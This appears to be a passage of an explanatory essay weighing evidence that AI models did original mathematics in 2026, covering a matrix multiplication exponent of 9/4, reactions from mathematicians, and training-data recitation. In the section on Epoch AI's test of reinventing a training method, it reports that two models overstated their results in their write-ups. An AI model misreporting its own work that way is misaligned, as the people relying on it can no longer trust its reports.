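| 3 | Ordinary method | 8 times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Best human result by 2024 | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's model, 2026 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | What many researchers expected to be possible | 4 times |

The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described an exponent of 2 as the goal mathematicians were slowly approaching.

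OpenAI's model reached 9/4 using Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum of tensors, which compares how hard different multiplication tasks are when very many copies of them must be done. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) separates the model's own contribution from this theory. The model's contribution is a construction that replaces many polynomial multiplications with fewer, using only simple linear operations to prepare the inputs and recover the outputs. Pass calls this a polynomial packing.

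The model's argument proved that fast algorithms exist but did not give an explicit one. Pass generalized the construction, combined several packings to increase the saving, and obtained an explicit algorithm that uses the same kind of block-by-block recursion as Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Three weeks after the release, Shpilka (2026) also gave an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

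Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote about OpenAI's release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He described the route to 9/4 as "a completely different approach" from the one behind the earlier records. This is compatible with Pass's account, since a new approach can use an old theory. The model worked within a published framework, but people had known of that framework for decades without finding this use for it.

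Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, a newsletter article, summarizes the second half, the proof that nothing beats 9/4:

1. Suppose that some algorithm did beat 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. Someone could then use it to compress, again and again, a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different.
3. Companion papers by the model prove that such networks can't become cheaper than a certain limit.
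4. Repeated compression would bring the cost below that limit, which is a contradiction.

Proof by contradiction is ancient, and sorting networks, which can do the test in step 2, are a standard topic in computer science. The step that links them to matrices is unfamiliar. The model gave each tensor, the object that represents a multiplication task, a number that behaves like a distance. For matrix multiplication, these distances form a triangle, and the ratio 9/4 comes from joining its corners to a central point with three equal arms. Maier calls the argument new but leaves its core for specialists to judge, and they had not published an assessment by the end of November. Its originality is therefore less certain than that of the construction Pass analysed.

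The earlier expectation that the exponent would be 2 is evidence against recitation. People who wrote about the problem mostly hoped for 2, so their text would have made a model more likely to try to prove the wrong statement. The same is true of the unit distance problem, where the model had to contradict Erdős. These cases resemble altered tests, in which the familiar answer is wrong, except that here nobody knew the correct one.

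### New answers and new methods

A known method can produce a new answer. On Schwartz's problem in First Proof, the systems proved an unpublished theorem by adapting a published proof. For the unit distance problem, the model took existing tools from algebraic number theory, which concerns generalizations of the whole numbers, and applied them to points on a plane. Nobody had used these tools to refute the conjecture before.

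Henry Yuen described a similar mixture when OpenAI's model extended his research on games whose players share quantum entanglement. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other fields. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque, with a leap of intuition at the decisive point. Outsiders would need the training data to look for the source of that leap, and without it even Yuen can say only that the techniques were probably known.

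Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, had a very different first impression of another proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximate solutions than a standard method gives. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she wrote that the AI proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" unlike the two that researchers had been using. She also found the paper unreadable without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. She wrote this within a day of the release, so it is only an early reaction. But someone who had worked on the problem for so long would probably have recognized a standard construction.

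The Riemann proof is the most impressive new answer, but so far it is among the least useful evidence of a new method. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Until somebody extracts the main ideas, nobody can tell which were already in the literature.

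A critic may reply that all these proofs combine material from the training data. Most of them probably do, but human proofs also combine known material. For Problem 10 in First Proof's second batch, the human authors described their own solution as an analogue of an existing argument about groups, carried over to objects called von Neumann algebras. They considered the transfer difficult, and none of the four AI systems managed it. Even when the existing argument is known, adapting it can be most of the work. The objection is therefore weak against the claim that models can do original mathematics in the sense that most mathematicians do. It is much stronger against the claim that a model invented a particular idea with no precedent, because outsiders can't establish that without access to the training data.

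### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI got a much less favourable result in another field. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently discovered. Two of the models had never seen the human method. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

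This is the same kind of test as asking a model trained on old text to rediscover relativity, with a gap of months instead of a century. A failure is also easier to interpret here, because the models were modern and strong, so weak basic skills are a less likely explanation.

Such a test goes out of date quickly. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so nobody can tell how much of their improvement came from that knowledge and how much from greater ability. Neither model fully solved the task, so knowing a method isn't always enough to make it work.

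The test covered only one invention, and neither of the two models that had not seen it was the internal model behind OpenAI's mathematical papers, so the test can't show that AI is generally bad at research outside mathematics. The score also measures how well a model's method worked, not how original it was. A model that invented something entirely new but less effective would have scored badly. Still, the figures are good evidence against the idea that models can match any recent human discovery, which someone might have expected from the mathematical results.

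### Doubts that remain after a correct proof

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes a deliberately vague prediction that some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. The results of 2026 confirm it. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which tools can do which tasks in which fields, how much they cost, how much supervision they need, and how often they succeed.

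Open problems don't fully answer the original objection, because a closed model's training data might include private notes, commissioned problems or drafts that nobody posted online. Mathematicians already use chatbots to check manuscripts and try out ideas, so some unfinished work has certainly reached the companies' servers, although there is no evidence that it contributed to any of these proofs. It is hard to believe that anyone had an unpublished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, given the fame and the million-dollar prize. A useful unpublished lemma or an abandoned strategy is much more plausible. First Proof reduced this risk for its second batch with an agreement among its contributors not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except through services that kept no data.

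Human help affects who or what deserves the credit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the work and Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. He began with an easier setting, then moved to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. The result shows what an expert and Claude can do together, but not that Claude could have done it alone or with a less skilled partner. First Proof's last two batches are better evidence of independent work, though on much easier problems.

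Companies also have little reason to publicize failures. The 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would represent a success rate of 93% if the model had attempted 400, and of less than 1% if it had attempted 40,000. The number of failures doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct or whether the model recalled them from training data, but it matters greatly for predicting whether the model will solve the next problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random selection of mathematicians' conjectures.

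It is uncertain how far success in mathematics extends to other fields, because mathematical answers can be checked unusually reliably. A developer can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and keep only a proof that Lean accepts. The same checks can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Experiments in AI training take longer and cost more than such checks, and their results can be ambiguous, which makes them easier for a model to overstate, as both models did in Epoch AI's test.

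Mathematics shows signs of this difference too. In First Proof's October test, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its solutions received negative average marks for exposition. Clear explanation is harder to check automatically than correctness. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that First Proof tests only the most clearly defined stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and developed the concepts needed to state it. They had no concrete proposal for testing whether a model can do the earlier stages. In law, medicine or business, choosing the question can be most of the job.
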